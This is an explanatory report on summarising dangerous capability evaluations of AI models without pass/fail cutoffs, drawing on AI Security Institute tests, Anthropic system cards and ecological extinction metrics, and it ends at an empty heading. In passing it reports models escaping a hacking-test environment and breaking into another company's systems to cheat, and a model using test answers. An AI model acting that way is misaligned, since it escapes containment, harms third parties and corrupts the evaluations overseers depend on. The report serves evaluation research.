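# Risk metrics without cutoffs for dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

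## What does a dangerous capability evaluation produce, and what does a summary leave out?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through work on a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Developers often base that decision on a cutoff, the score that separates a pass from a fail.

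Some other fields describe rare, severe outcomes without a cutoff. Banks and insurers use expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes. Ecologists use expected minimum population size, which they find by simulating many futures and averaging the lowest population reached in each. Either idea might carry over to AI models, but the results of an evaluation are messier than a list of financial losses or a count of animals.

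### From a threat to a score

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work backwards from the decision that a test has to inform. In their example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker starts with this threat model, an account of who could do what harm with the system's help, and narrows it to developers who already work at such facilities, over the next year and in one jurisdiction. These insiders know the site, so help with scouting it from outside would add little, but help with moving from machine to machine inside the network while still running malicious code would add a lot. Finally, the decision maker sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes real and stronger safeguards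 have to follow. Here it might be the ability to make those moves in a way that standard security software would probably miss.

Evaluators need tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's researchers build a suite of tasks, see how high a model can score, and tie each capability threshold to a measurable score. They mostly use the tasks as rule-out tests, in which a low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability, so misuse is implausible and no special safeguards are necessary.

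The tasks differ widely in cost and realism. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large developers, some assessments only compare a new model with an older one already judged safe by its developer. Others test a single bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills novices lack. In the most demanding, people work through a large part of a simulated attack, with and without the model. Small design choices can also change what a task measures. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may solve a hacking task from memory if the flaw appeared in its training data, or look up the answer if it has internet access. Without internet access, though, the test no longer resembles a real attack.

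A model rarely shows all it can do at the first prompt, so evaluators try to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This is called elicitation. Too little elicitation understates the model's ability, while tuning it to the test questions overstates that ability. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine governments and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to tune on part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and to report results only from the rest. Developers may also test a version of the model with fewer safety refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined attacker would still be able to use.

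All these pieces appear in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It finished the attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. If we count only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 scores zero, the same as a model that cannot complete the first step.

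### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability score measures how well a model does on a dangerous task, and in this report a higher score always means more danger. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a model could do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) put models under pressure, offered them dangerous tools, and found that a model's general capability had little to do with how safely it behaved.

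Propensity also differs from capability in that either too much or too little of a trait can spoil a result. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the standard statistical model of ability to traits such as risk aversion, and sets both a lower and an upper bound on the amount of a trait that suits a task. Since the scale has no single dangerous end, a summary that focuses on the highest scores would need further work before it could be used for propensity.

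In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous without misbehaving, because it can obediently help a criminal. Capability can also combine with propensity, such as a tendency to use a skill where nobody asked for it. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

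Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on much besides the model. Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder whose lower rungs, such as money, training, materials and access, are already in place. A model adds some of the missing rungs, so the risk it creates depends on whether the user is a novice, a trained expert or a state. The biology results he cites show that a high score can be a poor guide to harm. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage laboratory work.

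AISI had a similar reservation about "The Last Ones". The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI has since closed part of that gap with a harder network, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke through in every completed run, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. However, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capability and not the risk from the public versions.

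Any measure from finance is limited here because capability scores are not in units of harm, whereas a bank's losses are already in money. Averaging the highest scores does not convert them into amounts of harm.

### What a result can vary over

Run the same model on the same task twice and the outcome may differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single try. With five tries per task it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. They estimate these figures by counting combinations. If a model succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, then for k attempts picked at random from the m

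- the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k);
- the chance that all succeed is C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Averaging over tasks gives the figures above.

With three completions in ten attempts on "The Last Ones" and k = 5, the first formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, and the second gives zero. An attacker would probably fail on a single try but very likely get through at least once in five. The 92% is rough because it comes from only ten attempts. It also assumes that a failed try does the attacker no harm, which holds in a simulation where alarms have no consequences but much less well on a real network.

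Results also vary from task to task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test could have used other questions. NIST's method also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models it studied averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about simple tables, they were fairly consistent on any given question and varied more between questions. On logic problems, they were less consistent on the same question. The average doesn't show this difference, but someone planning to misuse a model would care whether it fails at certain things or only fails occasionally.

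A model's results also depend on who uses it and how. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so a score means little unless the budget is reported with it. The scaffold, which is the program that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop, also affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models each worked through the same 15 customer-service tasks with four different scaffolds. GPT-4o scored 0.667 with the best scaffold and 0.400 with the worst. Each model tried each task only once per scaffold, so the evidence is weak, but the same scaffold came last for all three models. Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank against each other.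 *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds and found values from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. Since attackers keep finding better methods, one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Finally, the model itself changes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier checkpoint. The later checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

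An evaluator who publishes a summary has to state which of these kinds of variation it covers, because a phrase like "the worst 5%", where worst means highest-scoring, could refer to any of them. The worst 5% of attempts shows what a lucky attacker gets, the worst 5% of tasks shows where the model is strongest, and the worst 5% of users shows what skilled people can do with it. For models that do not exist yet, the worst 5% is a forecast. The International Network advises evaluators to choose the statistic to fit the purpose, with a mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It adds that even the method of combining repeated attempts at one task affects what the evaluation measures.

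### Means, quantiles and exceedance curves

Consider an invented example. Two models each attempt ten dangerous tasks, and each task gets one capability score from 0 to 100.

- Model A scores 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 55, 58 and 59.
- Model B scores 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 61 and 95.

Attempts, users and elicitation stay fixed here, so scores vary only between tasks. Let X be the score on a task drawn uniformly at random from the ten.

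The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n. It is 34.7 for model A and 25.6 for model B.

A quantile is the score that a given share of the results do not exceed. Formally, the quantile at share q is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ q. At q = 0.5, the median, it is 30 for model A and 15 for model B. At q = 0.8, model A's quantile is still much higher, at 55 compared with 20. At q = 0.9, model B's is higher, at 61 compared with 58.

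An exceedance curve keeps all the results. For every possible level x it gives the probability that the outcome is worse than x, which for capability scores means higher: S(x) = P(X > x). These are some of its values in the example:

| Level x | Model A: share of tasks above x | Model B: share of tasks above x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 70% | 20% |
| 30 | 50% | 20% |
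| 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 60 | 0% | 20% |
| 80 | 0% | 10% |
| 95 | 0% | 0% |

Both curves start at 100% on the left and step down to the right. Model B's falls steeply to 20% by a score of 20, stays flat until it drops to 10% at 61, and reaches zero at 95. Model A's falls in small, fairly even steps up to 40 and reaches zero at 59. Model A's curve is higher from 5 to 55, the two coincide from 55 to 58, and model B's is higher after that. The area under each curve equals that model's mean, so the mean reduces each curve to one number and doesn't show that they cross.

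The mean, the quantile and the exceedance curve are threshold-free metrics, meaning that they need no cutoff on the outcome scale, whereas "the share of tasks above 50" does. They still require evaluators to pick the tasks, weight them and set the token budget. A quantile also needs a value of q, which in this example determines which model looks worse. AISI's task-length horizon, for example, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI did not have to decide how many minutes count as dangerous, but it did have to choose the 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Scoring single attempts as success or failure can also involve a cutoff, which a threshold-free summary of the results will not remove.

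Which of the two models is more dangerous depends on how the tasks are related. Model A is the better attacker on most of the scale and on average. Model B is close to useless on eight of the ten tasks and close to perfect on one. If the tasks are alternative routes to the same harm, an attacker needs only the best route, and model B's 95 matters more than any other score. If they are stages of a single attack, model B may fail at one of the two tasks where it scored 5, long before it reaches the task where it scored 95.

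## How much can a pass/fail verdict depend on where the cutoff sits?

A pass/fail verdict can flip when the cutoff moves by a few points, even if no score changes. In the example above, models A and B each attempted ten dangerous tasks. The table counts the tasks on which each model scores above each of three nearby cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Model A: tasks above it | Model B: tasks above it |
|---|---|---|
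| 60 | 0 | 2 |
| 57 | 2 | 2 |
| 54 | 3 | 2 |

With a cutoff of 60, model B looks more dangerous. At 57 the two tie, and at 54 model A looks more dangerous. Three of model A's scores (55, 58 and 59) lie just below 60, so lowering the cutoff slightly adds them to its count. Model B has no scores between 20 and 61, so its count stays at two for any cutoff in that range. A verdict is sensitive to the cutoff when many scores lie near it. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the count at several cutoffs, which gives part of the exceedance curve.

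To turn these counts into one verdict per model, evaluators need a second cutoff, which is the number of tasks where a model must cross the score cutoff to count as dangerous. Depending on the two cutoffs, the same twenty scores can produce all four possible pairs of verdicts. If the required number of tasks is two, only model B counts as dangerous at a score cutoff of 60, but both models do at 57. If it is three, neither model counts as dangerous at 60, and only model A does at 54.

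### Chance near a cutoff

Those scores were fixed, but a real score also depends on luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45%, meaning that it would solve 45% of a very large collection of similar tasks, and the cutoff is 50%. On a test of 50 tasks, the model reaches the cutoff if it solves at least 25. If the tasks are independent, the number solved, X, follows a binomial distribution, and

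P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(50 − k) ≈ 0.284,

where the sum runs over k from 25 to 50. So the model reaches a cutoff above its true ability about 28% of the time. On a test of 500 tasks it would have to solve 250, and the same kind of sum gives about 1.4%. The table shows the chance of reaching the cutoff for some other true success rates.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching 50% on 50 tasks | Chance of reaching 50% on 500 tasks |
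|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 45% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 49% | 50% | 34% |
| 55% | 80% | 99% |

The typical error in a measured success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of tasks. For a true rate of 45%, that is about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.2 points with 500. If the cutoff is 50%, the model is 5 points below it, which is less than the typical error with 50 tasks but more than twice the typical error with 500. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and even 500 are too few to show reliably that a model with a true rate of 49% is below the cutoff.

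For a rule-out test, the bottom row shows the worse mistake. A model with a true rate of 55% misses the cutoff in about one in five 50-task tests, and its developer would then be reassured by the result. The verdict also depends on whether the rule says "at least 50%" or "more than 50%". Under the second wording, 25 solved tasks are no longer enough, and the 45% model's chance of crossing drops from 28% to 20%.

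### Claude Opus 4.5

Several real results have fallen close to a cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers two capability thresholds from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a state with moderate resources develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

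Most of the tests were rule-out tests, so a score above the cutoff does not show that the model has the ability, only that this test can no longer rule it out. These are some of the cutoffs and results:

| Test | Cutoff | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal AI research suite | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 100× | 252× at best; mean also above 100× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× |
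| Building a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 at best; mean below 0.9 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 93.7% of basic tests; 69.37% of complex tests |
| Hard software engineering tasks | more than 22.5 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Virology trial: experts' scores with the model, relative to internet only | more than 2× | 1.97× |
| Virology trial: critical errors per protocol | fewer than 4.5 of 18 | 5.8 |

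The score of 0.604 is a weighted average over research tasks that allow partial credit. Anthropic weighted each task by its quality and how well it covers important research skills. It set the cutoff conservatively but calls the line between weak and strong performance "subjective". Slightly different weights could have put the model on the other side of the cutoff.

In other rows, the verdict depends on which number evaluators compare with the cutoff. The compiler passes the basic tests but fails the complex ones, which Anthropic equates to about 40 hours of human work. The verdict on the scaffold task differs between the best attempt and the average.

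The virology trial came closest to a cutoff that the company had registered in advance. Experts with PhDs had to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with the model averaged 0.668, which implies about 0.339 for the group with only the internet. The model group's average was about 0.01 short of the 0.678 needed to reach the cutoff. Anthropic's next system card gives the average for Opus 4.5 users as 0.61, which is 0.058 lower, or about six times that gap. The control group's score may have changed as well, so we can't tell from the new figure alone which side of the cutoff the model belongs on.

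Anthropic also tested several snapshots (versions of the model saved during training) and reported the highest score for many tests. This guards against understating what the model can do, but makes it more likely that the model crosses a cutoff by luck. If five snapshots each had a true success rate of 45% and took independent 50-task tests, each would have a 28.4% chance of scoring at least 50%. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.284)^5, or about 81%. Real snapshots usually take the same tests, so their results are correlated and the chance is lower.

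The outcome did not depend on a single cutoff. One team at Anthropic reported on the model's capabilities, and a second team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then concluded that the model had crossed neither capability threshold. They released it with safeguards at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level the company had already applied to earlier models.

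Since the benchmarks could no longer rule out AI R&D-4, the decision also drew on a survey of 18 employees, most of them heavy users of the company's coding tool. None thought that the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job. The survey had its own cutoffs. It counted as a rule-out only if fewer than half of the participants said yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Eight of the 18 could have said yes, and the survey could still have counted as a rule-out.

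Anthropic gave another reason, that the model had "just barely" reached the benchmark cutoffs. This reason depends on how far the results were from the cutoffs, which a pass/fail verdict leaves out. "Just barely" fits the 0.604 result, but not the 16.5-fold speedup on a test with a cutoff of 4.

### Later models, and cutoffs that moved

The same difficulties came up in February 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generally weaker model. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 on the research suite, again just over 0.6. On the hard software tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 and Sonnet 4.6 21.7, both just under the cutoff of 22.5. If we treat the 45 tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the typical error could be as large as three tasks, more than twice either model's distance from the cutoff. Repeating each task ten times, as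 Anthropic's rule requires, doesn't remove this error, which comes from the choice of tasks.

One virology test has two cutoffs. A score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 capability threshold, a score above 80% is evidence that the model has reached it, and a score in between calls for more testing. Opus 4.6, the stronger model, scored 79% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 84%, so only the weaker model scored above the upper cutoff. The middle zone avoids forcing a yes or no on unclear results, but a score can now fall close to either of two cutoffs. The different results had no practical effect here, because both models had ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

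Elicitation can also move a model across a cutoff. On the low-level code task, Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Some results above a cutoff are invalid. Sonnet 4.6 appeared to beat the human baseline in two attempts at a forecasting task, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test answers.

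In the virology trial for Opus 4.5, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would have been a warning sign. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered this cutoff to 1.8, on the grounds that the new figure better reflects the obstacles people meet when carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. This is plausible, since even one critical error would probably ruin the protocol. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the verdict is the same under either cutoff, but the margin is 4.8 errors under the new one and would have been 2.1 under the old one.

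By this point most of the automated tests for AI R&D-4 had stopped being useful, and the decision on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a new survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and reported that they had misread the question or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 out of 16.

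METR, an evaluation organisation, examined this survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw a 0.1% chance would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also found that one of the five employees had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it based that conclusion on its own tests and months of public use, and judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

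All these cases come from Anthropic, whose rules are not unusually vague for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against practices from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. It hoped that reaching a threshold would also help persuade governments and other companies to act. But when it replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say whether they had passed it.

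Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. The models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

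Sampling noise explains only part of this. With enough tasks, evaluators could establish whether a model's true score on the research suite is above 0.6. They still wouldn't know whether a model that scores 0.6 can do a researcher's job, because the suite's tasks are short and well defined, while the job involves weeks of work with other people. For CBRN-4, Anthropic admits that it has a limited understanding of the states concerned and of how a model's abilities would translate into real danger. A continuous summary would show how far a score lies from the cutoff, but not what the score implies about real-world ability or danger.

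The capability thresholds are also open to interpretation because they are written in words. According to Anthropic's (2026) public change log for the policy, the version 3.0 threshold for AI research referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers took to mean either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 settled on the first meaning in April. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

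### What cutoffs are good for

A developer can fix a cutoff before seeing the results, which makes a bad score harder to explain away and lets outsiders notice when the rule changes. We can compare 4.5 critical errors with 1.8 only because Anthropic published both numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly argues that if a company never states how much total risk it will accept, its choice of safeguards sets a limit implicitly, and outsiders have little to check that choice against.

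Precise rules also make breaches visible. In 2024, Anthropic reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. If the policy had only promised "regular" testing, nobody could have called the delay a breach. Precision matters more now that frameworks have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks would also be hard to enforce because they define acceptable risk with words like "severe" and give no measurable conditions.

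A cutoff can also commit a company to act. Anthropic says its if-then rules led it to build better classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) in time to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy.

Without a cutoff, a series of small increases may never prompt anyone to act. On a set of creative biology questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.488, Opus 4.5 scored 0.524 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.603. Biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic found it unclear what score would be worrying, and warned that comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important line. It therefore does not treat this test as strong evidence for ruling out the higher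 capability threshold.

Developers can allow for error by placing the cutoff well below the level that worries them, but it is hard to decide how far below. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling of its models. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead.

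### Reporting a result and triggering an action

A cutoff can be used to report a result or to trigger an action, and the two uses raise different objections. Reporting only that a score is "above the cutoff" leaves out how far above it is, how uncertain it is and whether it is a mean or a maximum. A developer can fix this by publishing the score, the cutoff and the likely error together. Even "0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6" is much more informative than "crossed", and reporting it this way doesn't change the rule for what happens next.

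Even with better reporting, developers need a trigger, because they have to either release a model or hold it back, and a rule that requires a particular safeguard needs a condition for when it applies. If evaluators replace the share of tasks above a cutoff with an average of the worst scores, somebody still has to decide which average is too high. The objection to using cutoffs as triggers is that a small error, or a developer's reluctance to declare a threshold crossed, can change a major decision.

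How much this matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the cutoff. Crossing 0.6 on the research suite only led to closer scrutiny, so a false alarm took some staff time. The same error would be far more serious if a company could not release a model that crossed the cutoff. With graded responses, less changes at each cutoff, and a developer can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed one. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, which was in a "gray zone" on AI R&D-4, by preparing the risk report that its policy requires above that threshold. The other requirement, ASL-3 security, was already in place.

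This precaution was practical because it required one report and security measures the company already had. At higher levels, Anthropic expects that a single company may be unable to put some safeguards in place. It cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". A developer that is unsure whether its model has crossed such a threshold cannot simply apply the safeguards anyway.

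## Why did ecologists propose expected minimum population size?

Ecologists also rely on cutoffs, which can be just as sensitive. They usually measure the threat to a species by the probability that it will die out, or fall below a chosen size, within a set number of years. In *Expected minimum population size as a measure of threat*, McCarthy and Thompson (2001) argued that these probabilities are hard to estimate because they change abruptly over a narrow range of conditions, and proposed using the expected minimum population size instead.

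### Simulating many futures

All these figures come from population viability analysis, in which researchers build a model of a population and simulate its future many times. The model describes how births, deaths and crowding change the population from one year to the next, with random variation for good and bad years. McCarthy, Andelman and Possingham (2003), in *Reliability of Relative Predictions in Population Viability Analysis*, used a simple one, the Ricker model:

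Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ × exp(a − bNₜ + σεₜ)

Here Nₜ is the population in year t, a sets how fast a small population grows, b sets how strongly crowding slows that growth, σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations, and εₜ is drawn at random each year from a standard normal distribution. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.0001, the population tends towards a/b = 1,000, with random fluctuations above and below that level. More detailed models distinguish animals by age or by the patch of habitat they live in.

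Researchers estimate the model's parameters from field data and then run it, for example 1,000 times over 100 years. Each run is one possible future. Here is an invented example with only four futures, each starting from 100 animals:

| Future | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Lowest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 125 | 100 |
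| 4 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The extinction probability is the share of futures in which the population reaches zero during the assessment period, the time over which researchers summarise the risk. The population reaches zero only in future 4, so the extinction probability is 25%.

The quasi-extinction probability is the share of futures in which the population falls below a chosen size at least once during that period. For a size of 50, the probability is 50%, because futures 2 and 4 fall below 50. Future 2 counts even though the population recovers to 70. For a size of 30 the probability is 25%, and for a size of 90 it is 75%.

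The expected minimum population size is the average of the lowest sizes in the last column, (80 + 40 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 55.

Ecologists often prefer quasi-extinction to extinction because their models are least reliable for very small populations, where animals may fail to find mates and a few chance deaths can matter a lot. They also want to know about severe declines that stop short of extinction. But someone has to choose the population size that counts as quasi-extinction, and the table shows how much the estimated risk depends on that choice.

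### Risks that change abruptly

The probability of extinction within a century is near 0 for a large, stable population and near 1 for a tiny one with poor habitat, and it rises from one to the other over a fairly narrow range of conditions. In that range, a small error in an estimated growth rate can change the prediction from likely survival to likely extinction. Outside it, populations in quite different situations get practically the same probability.

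Much larger simulations have since supported the claim that the change is abrupt. Ball, Balmford and colleagues (2024), in *A general relationship between extinction risk and carrying capacity*, ran about 5 billion simulations of more than 1,700 model populations. They varied the carrying capacity K, which is the number of animals that the habitat can support, from 1 to 3 million, and recorded the share of populations that died out within 100 years. The results closely followed an S-shaped curve,

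P(extinction) = 1 − exp(−exp(a + bK^γ)),

where a, b and γ are constants that differ between populations (a and b have different meanings here from those in the Ricker model). In one set of runs, the entire change in extinction probability took place between a carrying capacity of 10 and one of about 100. An ecologist who knew only that the habitat could support somewhere between 10 and 100 animals could say almost nothing about the risk. If the carrying capacity were somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000, the uncertainty would hardly matter, but the extinction probability would not help to rank populations in that range either.

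### An average over every cutoff

The expected minimum needs no chosen size because it combines the quasi-extinction probabilities for all sizes. To see why, let N₀ be the starting size, M the lowest size in a given future, and Q(x) the probability that M is at or below x. This is the quasi-extinction probability at size x. (Whether we count a population that falls exactly to x makes no difference to the result.)

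Since the starting size counts as part of the future, M lies between 0 and N₀. Now move x from 0 up to N₀ and score 1 while x is below M and 0 afterwards. The total score is the length of the stretch from 0 to M, which is M itself:

M = ∫₀^N₀ 1[M > x] dx

Averaging both sides over all futures turns the score at each x into the probability that M is greater than x, and that probability is 1 − Q(x). Therefore

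E[M] = ∫₀^N₀ (1 − Q(x)) dx.

In the example with four futures, 1 − Q(x) is 75% for sizes from 0 to 40, 50% from 40 to 80, and 25% from 80 to 100. The integral is 40 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.25 = 55, the same as the average of the lowest sizes in the four futures.

Ecologists call the plot of Q(x) against x a quasi-extinction risk curve. It is an exceedance curve for population size, where lower values are worse. The expected minimum, which McCarthy and colleagues describe as a summary of this curve, is the area above it between 0 and N₀.

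This makes the expected minimum a threshold-free metric, although it still depends on the model and the assessment period. A longer period can lower it but never raise it, because a population's lowest point cannot rise as years are added. The integral also gives every cutoff equal weight, so a fall from 100 animals to 90 lowers the result as much as a fall from 10 to 0. Suppose two populations start at 100. One always drops to 50 and then recovers, while the other has an even chance of dying out or never declining. Both have an expected minimum of 50, but their extinction probabilities are 0% and 50%.

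### A worked example

A simple model shows how differently the two kinds of summary can behave. Suppose the logarithm of population size follows Brownian motion without drift, a continuous random walk that is equally likely to go up or down. Holmes, Sabo and colleagues show in *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting* that random walks of this kind, with a drift term and sometimes an extra source of noise, approximate many population models that are more complicated, including one of Chinook salmon with five age classes. The approximation is useful for declines to moderately small sizes, but less so for declines to the last few animals.

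If the logarithm of population size typically fluctuates by σ each year, its change after T years has a standard deviation of s = σ√T. With σ = 0.1 and T = 100, s is 1, and about two thirds of populations end up between 37% and 272% of their starting size. Either halving σ to 0.05 or shortening the period to 25 years reduces s to 0.5.

To find the chance that a population ever falls to a fraction f of its starting size, consider the moment when it first gets there. From then on it is equally likely to finish above or below that level, so half of the populations that reach the level finish below it. Every population that finishes below the level must also have crossed it at some point. The chance of ever reaching the level is therefore twice the chance of finishing below it:

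P(lowest size ≤ f × N₀) = 2Φ(ln f / s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Putting this probability into the integral gives the expected minimum as a share of the starting size:

E[M] / N₀ = 2 exp(s²/2) Φ(−s)

The table gives results for four values of s.

| s | Chance of ever falling to 50% of the starting size | Chance of ever falling to 10% | Expected minimum, as a share of the starting size |
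|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 25% | 34% |
| 1 | 49% | 2.1% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.0004% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | practically 0% | 83% |

Each time s halves, the expected minimum rises by 13 to 18 percentage points, while the chance of falling to 10% of the starting size drops first by a factor of 12, then by a factor of about 5,000, and then to almost zero. If ecologists estimated s at 0.5 when it was really 1, their expected minimum would be too high by about a third, but their estimate of the chance of falling to 10% would be too low by a factor of about 5,000. The main argument for the expected minimum is that it is less sensitive to such errors, since field data rarely allow a precise estimate of yearly fluctuations.

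The same stability is a weakness if near-extinction is the main concern. The population with an expected minimum of 52% is about 5,000 times as likely to lose nine tenths of its animals as the one with 70%, but a reader could not guess that from two such moderately different figures. The expected minimum barely reflects this risk because sizes below 10% of the start make up only a tenth of the integral's range, and when s is 1 the probability of reaching any of them is at most 2.1%. Removing the risk entirely would raise the expected minimum by at most 0.1 × 2.1%, or about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the rise from 52% to 70% comes from milder declines becoming less common.

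### Ranking species with little data

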